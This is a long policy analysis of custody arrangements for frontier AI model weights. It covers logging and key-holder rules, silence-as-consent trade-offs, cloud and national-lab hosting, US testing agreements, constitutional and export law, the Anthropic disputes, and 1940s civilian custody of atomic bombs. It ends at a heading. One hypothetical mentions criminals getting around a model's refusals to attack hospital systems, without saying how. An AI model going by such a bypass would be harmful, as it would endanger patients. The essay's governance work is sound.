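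Both sides may have reasons to alter the logs, so neither should keep the only copy. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone could still cut off the end of the chain or rebuild all of it, so an outside party needs its own copy. The logs will also contain Marlow's research plans and its customers' requests. To protect privacy, the custodian's staff could be allowed to see who ran what and when, but to open the contents only on a stated suspicion. This could make a plot harder to detect, since Davidson and colleagues expect the signs to be spread thinly over many ordinary-looking sessions.

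Deadlock can arise when the key-holders split, or when Marlow and the custodian disagree about what the charter allows. A sensible rule for both cases is that anything the charter permitted before the dispute stays permitted until it is resolved, and anything new waits. The custodian then can't shut Marlow down by refusing to meet, and Marlow can't use a dispute to get a new fine-tuning job. The rule still favours the custodian, which loses nothing by waiting while Marlow's rivals move ahead. An arbitrator with a deadline of about ten days would limit the harm to Marlow.

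### When nobody answers

Software escrow treats a supplier's silence as consent, which makes sense when the supplier may be bankrupt and have nobody left to reply. It is harder to decide whether to do the same for model weights. American officials faced a similar decision in the 1940s, when they planned how to hand atomic bombs to the military in an emergency.

Suppose that at 10 p.m. on a Saturday, Marlow learns that criminals have found a way around the model's refusals and are using the public service to break into hospital computers. Marlow's engineers have prepared a fine-tuning job that would close the gap, and they send the request to the custodian, but its reviewers don't answer because a storm has cut off their building.

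Under a default-open rule with a four-hour limit, the job starts at 2 a.m. on Sunday, but under a default-closed rule it waits until the reviewers return, say at 9 a.m. on Monday, 31 hours later. Marlow can switch off the service in the meantime, but that would also cut off any other hospitals using the same model to sort urgent cases.

Suppose the chief executive sends a request on the same night, with the same urgent description but a different dataset. Under the default-open rule, she has her altered model by two in the morning, and the reviewers don't find out until Monday. She could do the same without a storm by choosing a public holiday or having somebody cut the cable.

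A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *D* be the harm from delaying an honest request, *M* the harm from granting a malicious one, and *p* the probability that an unanswered request is malicious. Default-open does less harm on average only if

(1 − *p*) × *D* > *p* × *M*, which means *p* < *D* / (*D* + *M*)

If a malicious job would do 1,000 times as much harm as a delay, the limit on *p* is about 0.1 per cent. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious. That is only 0.01 per cent, so default-open looks like the better rule. But *p* concerns the requests that nobody answers. If the custodian accidentally misses 1 per cent of honest requests, while a plotter who chooses her moment meets silence 90 per cent of the time, then

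*p* = (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%

This is about nine times the limit. The numbers are invented, but in general a rule that rewards silence attracts the people who can arrange that silence.

Under a default-closed rule, however, anyone who can silence the custodian can stop the lab's new work. A rival state might find that easier than stealing the weights. Duty reviewers in several cities would help. So would a rule that lets emergency actions go ahead at once, with an alert to every key-holder, if they can't give a plotter a more dangerous model. Those actions are stopping the model, returning to an earlier approved version, and adding a filter that blocks certain requests. Under that rule, Marlow could have put an older version into service within minutes on Saturday night, which might have served the hospitals reasonably well.

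By default, the charter would prohibit changes to the weights. This rule will sometimes be wrong, for instance if every approved version has the same flaw and the hospitals can't do without the model, and the charter's drafters would have to accept that openly.

### Cloud companies

Large cloud companies already hold copies of other firms' frontier models. Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers use models from several developers. According to its documentation, each developer has a "model deployment account" in each region, which Amazon's Bedrock team runs and the developer can't enter. When a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the software for running and training it into that account. The developer therefore can't see the logs or customers' requests. Microsoft similarly says in its Azure documentation that it hosts OpenAI's models on its own machines and doesn't pass customers'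 prompts to OpenAI.

This looks like custody, since a working copy sits where the developer can't reach it. But that restriction protects customers from the developer. The weights' main protection from the cloud company is its contract with the developer and its internal rules. Amazon, for example, controls the machines, and staff with sufficient rights could presumably read the weights unless enclaves prevented it. The developer also keeps its own copy and can do what it likes with it, so Amazon has no say in whether Anthropic fine-tunes Claude on Anthropic's own systems.

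Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models as well as hosting them. Under the terms that the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods were due to end by 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. The terms counted models meant only for internal use or research as research methods, but not weights or the code for running and fine-tuning models. The companies have revised their agreement several times, so these dates may not be final. The licence lets Microsoft use the models but doesn't give it the power to refuse OpenAI the use of them.

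Cloud companies are nevertheless closer to exclusive custody than these arrangements suggest, because many labs rent the machines on which they train. The cloud company then physically holds the lab's own copy too, while the lab controls the accounts. Exclusive custody would require changing who administers the accounts, but not moving any files. The obvious objection is that Amazon and Microsoft would have little reason to refuse a request, because they have invested heavily in the labs they host and earn money whenever a model is in use.

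### National laboratories

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which look after the American nuclear stockpile, have begun to run frontier models. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer to speed up national security research, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute.

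To run a model on Los Alamos's own computer, a copy of the weights must be in that computer's memory in some form. Administrators of the machine could probably read it, unless OpenAI and the laboratory have added protection against that. If the machine is on a closed network, OpenAI also can't watch what the laboratory does with the model. Escrow restricts the developer, but this arrangement gives the state a copy that the developer can't supervise and leaves the developer as free to use its own copy as before.

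Storing weights at a weapons laboratory has security advantages, since the laboratories keep their classified weapons systems on networks with no outside connection. CSIS warns, however, that the surrounding research systems are less isolated, and that an intrusion aimed only at a company's AI secrets could look like spying on nuclear weapons. The government might then respond far more harshly than it would to ordinary commercial theft, a prospect that may deter some thieves but also makes a misunderstanding more dangerous.

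As the laboratories become harder to break into, attackers have more reason to target their partners. CSIS cites the example of Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state that has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect data. A well-guarded copy at Los Alamos does not protect the other copies, and the same would be true with any custodian if the developer kept a copy of its own.

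### The American testing agreements

The United States government also has two overlapping arrangements for examining models before release. The older one consists of agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own in May 2026, as Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or missing safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do without those restrictions. The agreements also allow experts from several agencies to test models in classified environments.

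The government can't use these agreements to withhold a model. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* describes them as voluntary commitments that a company may abandon at any time, and notes that no law lets CAISI delay or block a release. A tester who finds something alarming can only report it and rely on the company or another part of government to act.

The second arrangement began on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order that the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency would identify using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other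 trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners. Under the order, none of this may be read as a mandatory licence. The framework is an unusually strong default-open rule, because the developer may go ahead after the 30 days if the government has not responded, and even if it has objected.

Officials finished the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, so its contents are known mainly from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Officials from several agencies would take part in reviewing the models. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, detailed logs would record who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".

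### Weights or only access?

Neither the order nor the published accounts of the CAISI agreements state that government testers receive the weights. The order uses the word "access" and requires protection of confidentiality and intellectual property, as well as protection against insiders. Testers can have access through an interface to a model running on the developer's machines, as most customers do.

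Two details leave open the possibility that testers get more than an interface. Axios reports that the models would be "stored" somewhere secure, which suggests a file in a particular place, though that place might belong to the developer. Testing in a classified environment with no outside connection would also normally require a copy of the model inside it. Most likely, the testers usually have an interface and sometimes work in a facility that contains a copy, but only the unpublished texts could confirm this.

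The limit on employees matters more for custody. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes it to mean that a developer's own staff would be restricted in using their model while Washington reviews it. This would be new, because earlier proposals often neglected what companies do privately with unreleased models. The phrase could also refer to government employees, since the order's demand for protection against insiders concerns the government's access.

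If Nolan is right, the restriction would be heavy. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026. A 30-day review would take up about three fifths of that time, during which the lab could not use its best model to build the next one. Companies are unlikely to have agreed to a complete ban. It seems more plausible that they agreed to give fewer people access and to record what those people do.

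The restriction would also begin late. Nolan reports that officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, rather than submitting early checkpoints. In the months before submission, a lab can use the model privately with no government involvement. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework.

### Changes since October 2026

The known changes since October concern who supervises the scheme, and none is known to alter what testers receive. In mid-October the framework was still secret. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. According to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, President Trump had by then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under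 Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice-president and treasury secretary among its members.

CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it may now answer to the White House. In November the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* quoted two unnamed former officials who said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributed this to a June instruction to pause public reports while officials carried out the new order.

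Some people think being closer to the president would help the centre, because it might get more money and attention. It would benefit from both. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and would pay for 50 hours on the training cluster in Marlow's example. But a body could not act as a check on the White House if the White House can remove its director in a week and stop its reports. The government is also not neutral towards the labs. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A government custodian with wide discretion to delay requests could easily have used delays to put pressure on the company.

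Six technology companies signed a separate, voluntary accord with the president in September. After officials met representatives of the signatories, the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The measures are audits and internal controls, and none of them involves moving model weights.

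The developer keeps its own usable copy in all of these arrangements, so none of them amounts to exclusive custody. A government review can inform a decision about release, and a cloud company can refuse to serve a model from its own machines, but neither can stop the developer from running the model elsewhere. Marlow's chief executive could decline to submit her model, or submit it and keep using her copy. Even if the framework limits what a company's staff may do during the 30 days, the people enforcing that limit at Marlow would presumably work for her.

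## Legal power to hold, withhold or seize weights

A custodian that refuses a developer's request needs legal backing if the developer objects, and protection if a government wants the weights. No American statute in force sets up such a custodian, and no court is known to have ruled on one. The best guides are the law on contracts, licences and seized property, and two disputes in 2026 between the US government and Anthropic.

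### Three legal footings

Marlow could create an escrow voluntarily, through a contract or a trust. A regulator could require one as a condition of a licence to develop frontier models. Congress could pass a statute that puts the weights in a public body's possession.

| | Contract or trust | Licence condition | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can amend it? | The parties together; for an irrevocable trust, usually only the beneficiaries or a court | The regulator, within its legal powers | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house |
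| Who can sue? | The parties and any named beneficiaries | The regulator and the developer | Those whom the statute allows, if they have suffered a concrete harm |
| What if the developer goes bankrupt? | Creditors may get the weights, unless a trust owns them | The duties continue | The public body keeps the weights |
| What if the developer changes hands? | A sale of shares changes nothing, but a buyer of the weights alone may escape | The regulator can require its approval first | Nothing changes |

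An escrow contract is easy to undo because the developer and the custodian can agree to end it without anyone else's consent. The developer could instead transfer the weights to an irrevocable trust, whose trustee would own them and could use them only for stated purposes. If the trust were charitable, the state's attorney general could sue on the public's behalf to enforce it.

A contract is most vulnerable when one party goes bankrupt. The managers of a bankrupt company may reject an unfinished contract, meaning the company stops performing it and owes damages. After a court let a licensor do this to a customer in 1985, Congress changed the law so that customers could keep using licensed technology and rely on a related escrow agreement. A custodian who holds weights to restrain Marlow isn't a customer, so this rule wouldn't protect it. If Marlow still owned the weights, a judge could approve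 their sale to pay creditors, perhaps free of the escrow. If a trust owned them, it would normally keep them, although creditors can sometimes undo a recent transfer made without fair payment.

A sale of shares poses less risk to an escrow agreement, because the company remains the party to its contracts. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. If it had agreed to deposit its weights with a custodian, the listing would not have ended the agreement, though new shareholders might elect directors who wanted to renegotiate it.

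A licence condition would bind Marlow even if it stopped cooperating. Bankruptcy law stops most creditors from acting against a bankrupt company but lets regulators act to protect public safety. The regulator could also require Marlow to get permission before changing owners, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with reactors. The condition would fail if Marlow could give up its licence and keep the weights, so the licence would need to stay in force until the regulator ended it. Reactor licences work this way, which prevents an owner from escaping its duties by closing the plant.

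Marlow would also have rights against the regulator. A company can usually demand a fair procedure before the government takes away a legal entitlement it already has. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), an analysis of the legal risks of restricting AI in the United States, advises regulators to define what a lab is entitled to and when the entitlement begins.

A statute is the hardest legal basis to change, but the president may be able to control a custodian set up by statute without amending it. Under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision, Congress could protect the heads of some commissions from dismissal over policy. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the commentator thezvi said goodbye to that precedent in mid-2026 while discussing *Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. If the protection is gone, a public custodian would need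 another source of independence, such as key-holders whom the president doesn't appoint.

### Compensation for taken weights

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Weights that a company keeps secret probably qualify as property, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as such. Monsanto had given regulators safety data on its pesticides, and the Court held that disclosing data submitted while the law promised confidentiality could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted later, when the law expressly allowed disclosure, because it had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its pesticides.

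Under this reasoning, Congress could apparently create an escrow simply by requiring anyone who wants a licence for a future model to deposit the weights, and treating each application as consent. But the Court limited that reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to support prices. The Court found a taking and refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that could justify it. It distinguished Monsanto's case partly because pesticides are dangerous. A frontier model that can break into hospital computer systems is also dangerous, so it is more like a pesticide than like raisins. The argument for a deposit rule would be weaker if the rule covered every large model, including harmless ones.

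The type of custody also matters. Exclusive custody of a model that Marlow has already trained looks like *Horne*, since the government removes the model itself. Under key custody Marlow keeps the file, so a court would more likely weigh the company's financial loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the kind of interference the government is imposing. Marlow would lose little if the custodian approved routine requests promptly. A backup deposit doesn't affect Marlow's own use, but a secret is valuable because others don't have it, so Marlow would have a strong claim if the custodian passed the copy to another agency or a rival.

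Compensation normally equals the market value of what the owner lost, not what the owner spent. Suppose Marlow trained its model for $100 million and a buyer would have paid $2 billion for exclusive use. The government would owe about $2 billion if it took the model permanently, and something like a rental price if it returned the model after six months. Owners usually have to claim the money afterwards. Courts rarely stop a taking that Congress has authorised if the owner can sue for payment, so the clause makes compulsory escrow expensive but doesn't forbid it.

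### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and a developer could argue that a custodian's refusal to release weights is censorship. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model but not the weights. Engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They see weights as instructions to a machine, like object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

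They rely on a case from the 1990s in which Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle without an export licence. A federal appeals court protected his human-readable source code but did not extend the protection to object code. The case is weak authority for either side. The court withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the State Department then settled, according to an article in Lawfare. Other courts have followed the opinion's reasoning on source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program that unlocked DVDs as speech and still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

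The argument for protecting weights as speech is that a language model's function is expressive. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the parts that make a model work may be inseparable from those that let it produce language. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech", though it admits that the point is contestable. The government would then have to pass strict scrutiny by showing that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is no broader than necessary. But in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, contributors who disagreed about the merits of a Californian safety bill agreed that the free-speech case against it was "quite weak".

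In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) defends First Amendment protection for model outputs, arguing in part that companies make editorial choices when they select training data and shape a model's guardrails. A custodian that refused a fine-tuning job because the new model might explain how to make a pathogen would have a strong safety reason. If it refused because the model might criticise the government, it would be overruling an editorial choice for a reason that courts almost never accept.

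In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the First Amendment status of weights unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to assume strong protection. They list four safeguards for a licensing scheme that restricts speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal. MIRI's page for a later version of their paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), describes the analysis as a starting point.

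To meet these safeguards, the charter of Marlow's custodian would need a deadline after which Marlow could go to court. Treating silence as refusal prevents a plotter from exploiting a storm, but a refusal that lasts until somebody answers isn't a prompt decision. The free-speech claim would be strongest if Marlow wanted to publish its weights, and much weaker if its chief executive only wanted to run an altered model in private.

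### Authority from Congress

A president who tried to seize weights without a new law would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Under the Court's more recent major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude from this that a system for approving frontier models needs new legislation. The same should apply to compulsory escrow, which goes further than approval.

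Courts can give the government more leeway when it invokes national security and cites a statute that might cover its action. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court, ruling in September 2026 on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, held that judges should resolve ambiguities in the government's favour. Declining to buy a product is much milder than seizing one, and Truman lost even though he had a war to point to. But a president might find it easier to defend an order restricting Marlow's use of its weights than one taking them away.

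The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most likely legal basis for a US government order controlling model weights. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to put government orders ahead of other work. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Act's information-gathering power to require developers to report who owned and possessed the weights of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The original Act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

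The government could therefore plausibly order Marlow to sell it answers from the model. Nobody has tested whether the government could demand the weights, or a version with the refusals trained out. According to press reports, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic. An American custodian would have offered little protection, because the president could have sent the custodian the same order. The Act also shields anyone who obeys an order from liability for damages, so a penalty clause in an escrow contract would be useless against such an order.

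### The Fable 5 directive

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards for public use. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known software flaws.

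The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq. Anthropic couldn't separate Americans from foreigners in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let a limited group of vetted users back into Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic cooperated instead of suing, but Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access.

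The US Commerce Department relied on its power over exports. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, but *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, describes how the department dropped it that May. By June 2026 officials were acting through a letter to a single company. Such a letter is hard to challenge quickly because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging agencies in court.

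An independent custodian would probably have received the letter directly, or had to obey it as soon as Marlow's equivalent at Anthropic did. Under exclusive custody, the custodian would have controlled the interface and might already have known each registered researcher's nationality, so some American research could have continued. It could hardly have known the nationality of hundreds of millions of public users. An independent body might have helped more by testing the alleged weakness before anyone acted, which it could have done without holding the weights. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) describes an open letter from security experts who disputed that Mythos was uniquely dangerous.

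Foreign key-holders would not solve the problem either. American export rules treat sending someone a key much like sending the technology itself, if the sender knows that the key will release it without a required licence. The government could therefore stop American holders from cooperating with foreign ones. An export order can't recall what is already abroad, so the foreign founders in Forethought's plan could get round one, but only if they already had the encrypted file and their parts of the key.

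Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A licence condition or statute could provide such a process, but a contract between Anthropic and a custodian could not bind the Commerce Department.

### The designation of Anthropic

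The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier out of defence work. He issued the formal decision on 3 March, under two statutes.

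Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California struck down the one made under the older military procurement law, calling the government's record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The judge found unlawful retaliation and no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 doesn't require the government to show malice, and that the decision followed from failed negotiations rather than from Anthropic's public statements.

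A custodian could have addressed one of the Pentagon's worries, that Anthropic might change the model. If the military's version had a fixed fingerprint and nobody could install an update without a key from a neutral party, Anthropic alone could not have altered it. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory offer updates. The judges also relied on evidence that Claude had refused some requests, which a custodian would not have changed because the refusals come from the weights. At the hearing in May, one judge called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

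A custodian with a veto might have made things worse. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. A custodian that could refuse the military's requests would be one more party with that control, and by the majority's reasoning it could also be a supply-chain risk. The result might have been different if Congress had written the limits on surveillance and weapons into law, because the Pentagon would have had to respect them whichever company it hired.

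The designation remains in force while the full D.C. Circuit considers Anthropic's 13 October request to rehear the case. A week after the request, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting it, arguing that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before carrying out the required review. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the brief also warns that developers can't keep safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had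 reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government can also weaken an escrow through procurement, without any designation. It may offer Marlow a large contract on condition that Marlow hands over a copy of the weights. Under backup escrow or key custody by private contract, Marlow and the custodian could agree to this unless a rule bound them both.

### A bill on handing over weights

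The closest Congress has come to requiring deposits is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. On request, developers of advanced systems would have to give the department whatever it needed for the programme, which could include a model's weights, code and training data. A developer that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, and Congress has not passed it.

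The bill would give the government a copy for testing and let the developer keep its own, so it would amount at most to backup escrow with a very powerful holder. The limits on how the department may use its copy therefore matter more than the duty to supply it. A statute for exclusive custody would also have to settle who may order the custodian to give up the weights. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the comparable power to the president in a single clause.

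## Civilian custody of atomic weapons, 1946 to 1950

The US Army built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, and it still held them when the war ended. In 1946 Congress gave them to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Until June 1950 the AEC had custody of every American atomic weapon, apart from short loans for military training. The armed forces would drop the bombs in a war, but they could not lawfully have them for that purpose until the president ordered the AEC to hand them over.

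Each side of the dispute that followed has its own official history. The military's is the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), and the Commission's is *Atomic Shield*, by its historians Hewlett and Duncan. *Hewlett and Duncan 1969*, from The President and the Bomb, reports that Hewlett could read the classified files but said AEC officials could change his text. The Defense Department's compilers admitted to borrowing liberally from other works, so the two histories may not be independent where they agree.

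### The Atomic Energy Act

The army preferred the May-Johnson bill of 1945, which it had helped to draft. The bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time board, and would have let serving officers sit on the board and fill the two full-time posts that ran the programme. Scientists from the Manhattan Project campaigned against it as a military takeover. The historian Alex Wellerstein calls that description "not entirely true" (Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*), and the bill allowed but did not require officers in these posts. But the bill lost support in late 1945, and President Truman withdrew his.

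In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that put civilians in charge. *The McMahon Bill*, a short history of its passage, lists Groves's objections. He thought the bill's security provisions were weak and the military's role too small, and he wanted part-time commissioners because he thought more eminent people would accept the job. He also opposed civilian custody of the weapons. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946, the House passed it on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

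The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a commission of five full-time members. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a kind of protection the Supreme Court had upheld in *Humphrey's Executor*. All plutonium and enriched uranium in the country became the Commission's property, with just compensation for any private owner. The Act also required the president to transfer to the Commission "all atomic weapons and parts thereof".

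The Act also made it unlawful for any person to make or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authorisation. The Act's definition of "person" included other government agencies, so the army, which had developed the weapon, now needed permission to own one.

Congress didn't shut the military out. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who proposed the Military Liaison Committee, said it would be unsatisfactory if that committee or its congressional counterpart met "a single closed door". The armed forces and Congress watched over the Commission through four bodies:

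| Body | Who belonged to it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Division of Military Application | AEC staff under a director from the armed forces | Manage the Commission's weapons work |
| Military Liaison Committee | Officers chosen by the service secretaries; from 1948, also a civilian chairman | Learn of and advise on all military matters, and appeal through a service secretary to the president |
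| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Nine senators and nine representatives, with at most five from one party in each group | Summon witnesses, consider every atomic energy bill, and be kept "fully and currently informed" by the Commission |
| Armed Forces Special Weapons Project | Service personnel, first under Groves | Train military teams and handle the services' side of work on the bombs |

The secretaries of war and the navy, not the Act, created the last of these in January 1947. It gave Groves a role in the programme he had just lost control of.

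### The clause that let the weapons out

Section 6 of the Act, on military uses, let the president direct the Commission "from time to time" to hand fissionable material or finished weapons to the armed forces for whatever use he "deems necessary in the interest of national defense". He could also authorise the armed forces to make or acquire atomic weapons themselves.

The clause sets no limit on how many weapons the president may hand over or how long the armed forces may keep them. It doesn't require an emergency or the agreement of the Commission or Congress. The Joint Committee could expect to hear about a delivery, but Congress would have had to change the law to prevent the next one. In April 1950 the Defense Department's general counsel read the clause the same way, advising that the president could direct the transfer of bombs or their parts and that nothing in the law prevented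 the department from receiving them.

Civilian custody therefore depended on the president's judgement. The Act stopped him from dismissing commissioners who disagreed with him, but he could take the weapons from them without dismissing anyone. The military only had to persuade a president, not get Congress to repeal civilian custody, and if one president refused, it could ask again or wait for the next. The transfers that began in June 1950 all took place without a repeal of the 1946 arrangement.

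The Act didn't settle who could order an atomic attack. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that people often cite the Act as the legal basis for the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons, although it regulates only who has physical access to them. In 1946 this gap mattered less than it might seem, since the armed forces couldn't use weapons they didn't have, but it left custody to provide some of the control that a rule about command should have provided.

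### About thirteen bombs, none of them assembled

The Manhattan Project's weapons passed to the Commission in the last weeks of 1946. On 3 April 1947 its chairman, David Lilienthal, briefed Truman on them at the White House. The written report left the number of weapons blank, and Lilienthal told him aloud that there were about thirteen. None was assembled, and there were no competent teams to assemble them. According to the Department of Defense history, Truman was shocked.

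Other accounts give different figures for the stock. Wellerstein describes it as fissile material for thirteen bombs and "some number" of the non-nuclear assemblies that went around it. A historical note in a document collection hosted by ICAAD puts it at parts for probably seven bombs. Both figures could be right if the Commission had more nuclear cores than complete sets of the other parts. The accounts agree that the country had no bomb ready to drop, and Wellerstein thinks an attack would have taken at least weeks to launch.

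The bombs were in this condition because a small group of gifted scientists had made them largely by trial and error, and most of those scientists had gone home. They left behind thousands of detailed reports, but no production lines or printed manuals. A finished bomb wouldn't have stayed ready either. Its trigger contained polonium-210, half of which decays in about twenty weeks, so custody meant regularly replacing the polonium as well as guarding the weapons.

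The arrangements at Sandia Base in New Mexico, where civilian engineers and army officers worked on the bombs together, were equally unready. Colonel Gilbert Dorland had personal charge of the weapon materials there and took orders about them from Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager. In everything else he answered to the base commander, General Robert Montague, who reported to Groves. The AEC therefore legally owned the materials but depended on an officer whose career other officers controlled.

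In August 1947 the Commission proposed making its own local manager, Carroll Tyler, personally responsible for the stockpile, while Montague provided the storage and the guards. Groves replied that Tyler could hardly be responsible for weapons unless he also commanded the troops who guarded them. The Commission never really answered this objection. The two sides issued a joint directive that divided the duties at Sandia. The arrangement worked well enough, but the Commission had to give up its claim to complete authority over custody.

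The Commission legally owned the weapons but did not always know what the military was doing with them. In November 1947 the Air Force and the special weapons project were about to hold an exercise with atomic weapons. Commissioner Lewis Strauss found out only by chance, too late for the Commission to send observers. The military called its failure to notify the Commission an oversight, and Lilienthal accepted the explanation.

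### The military's case

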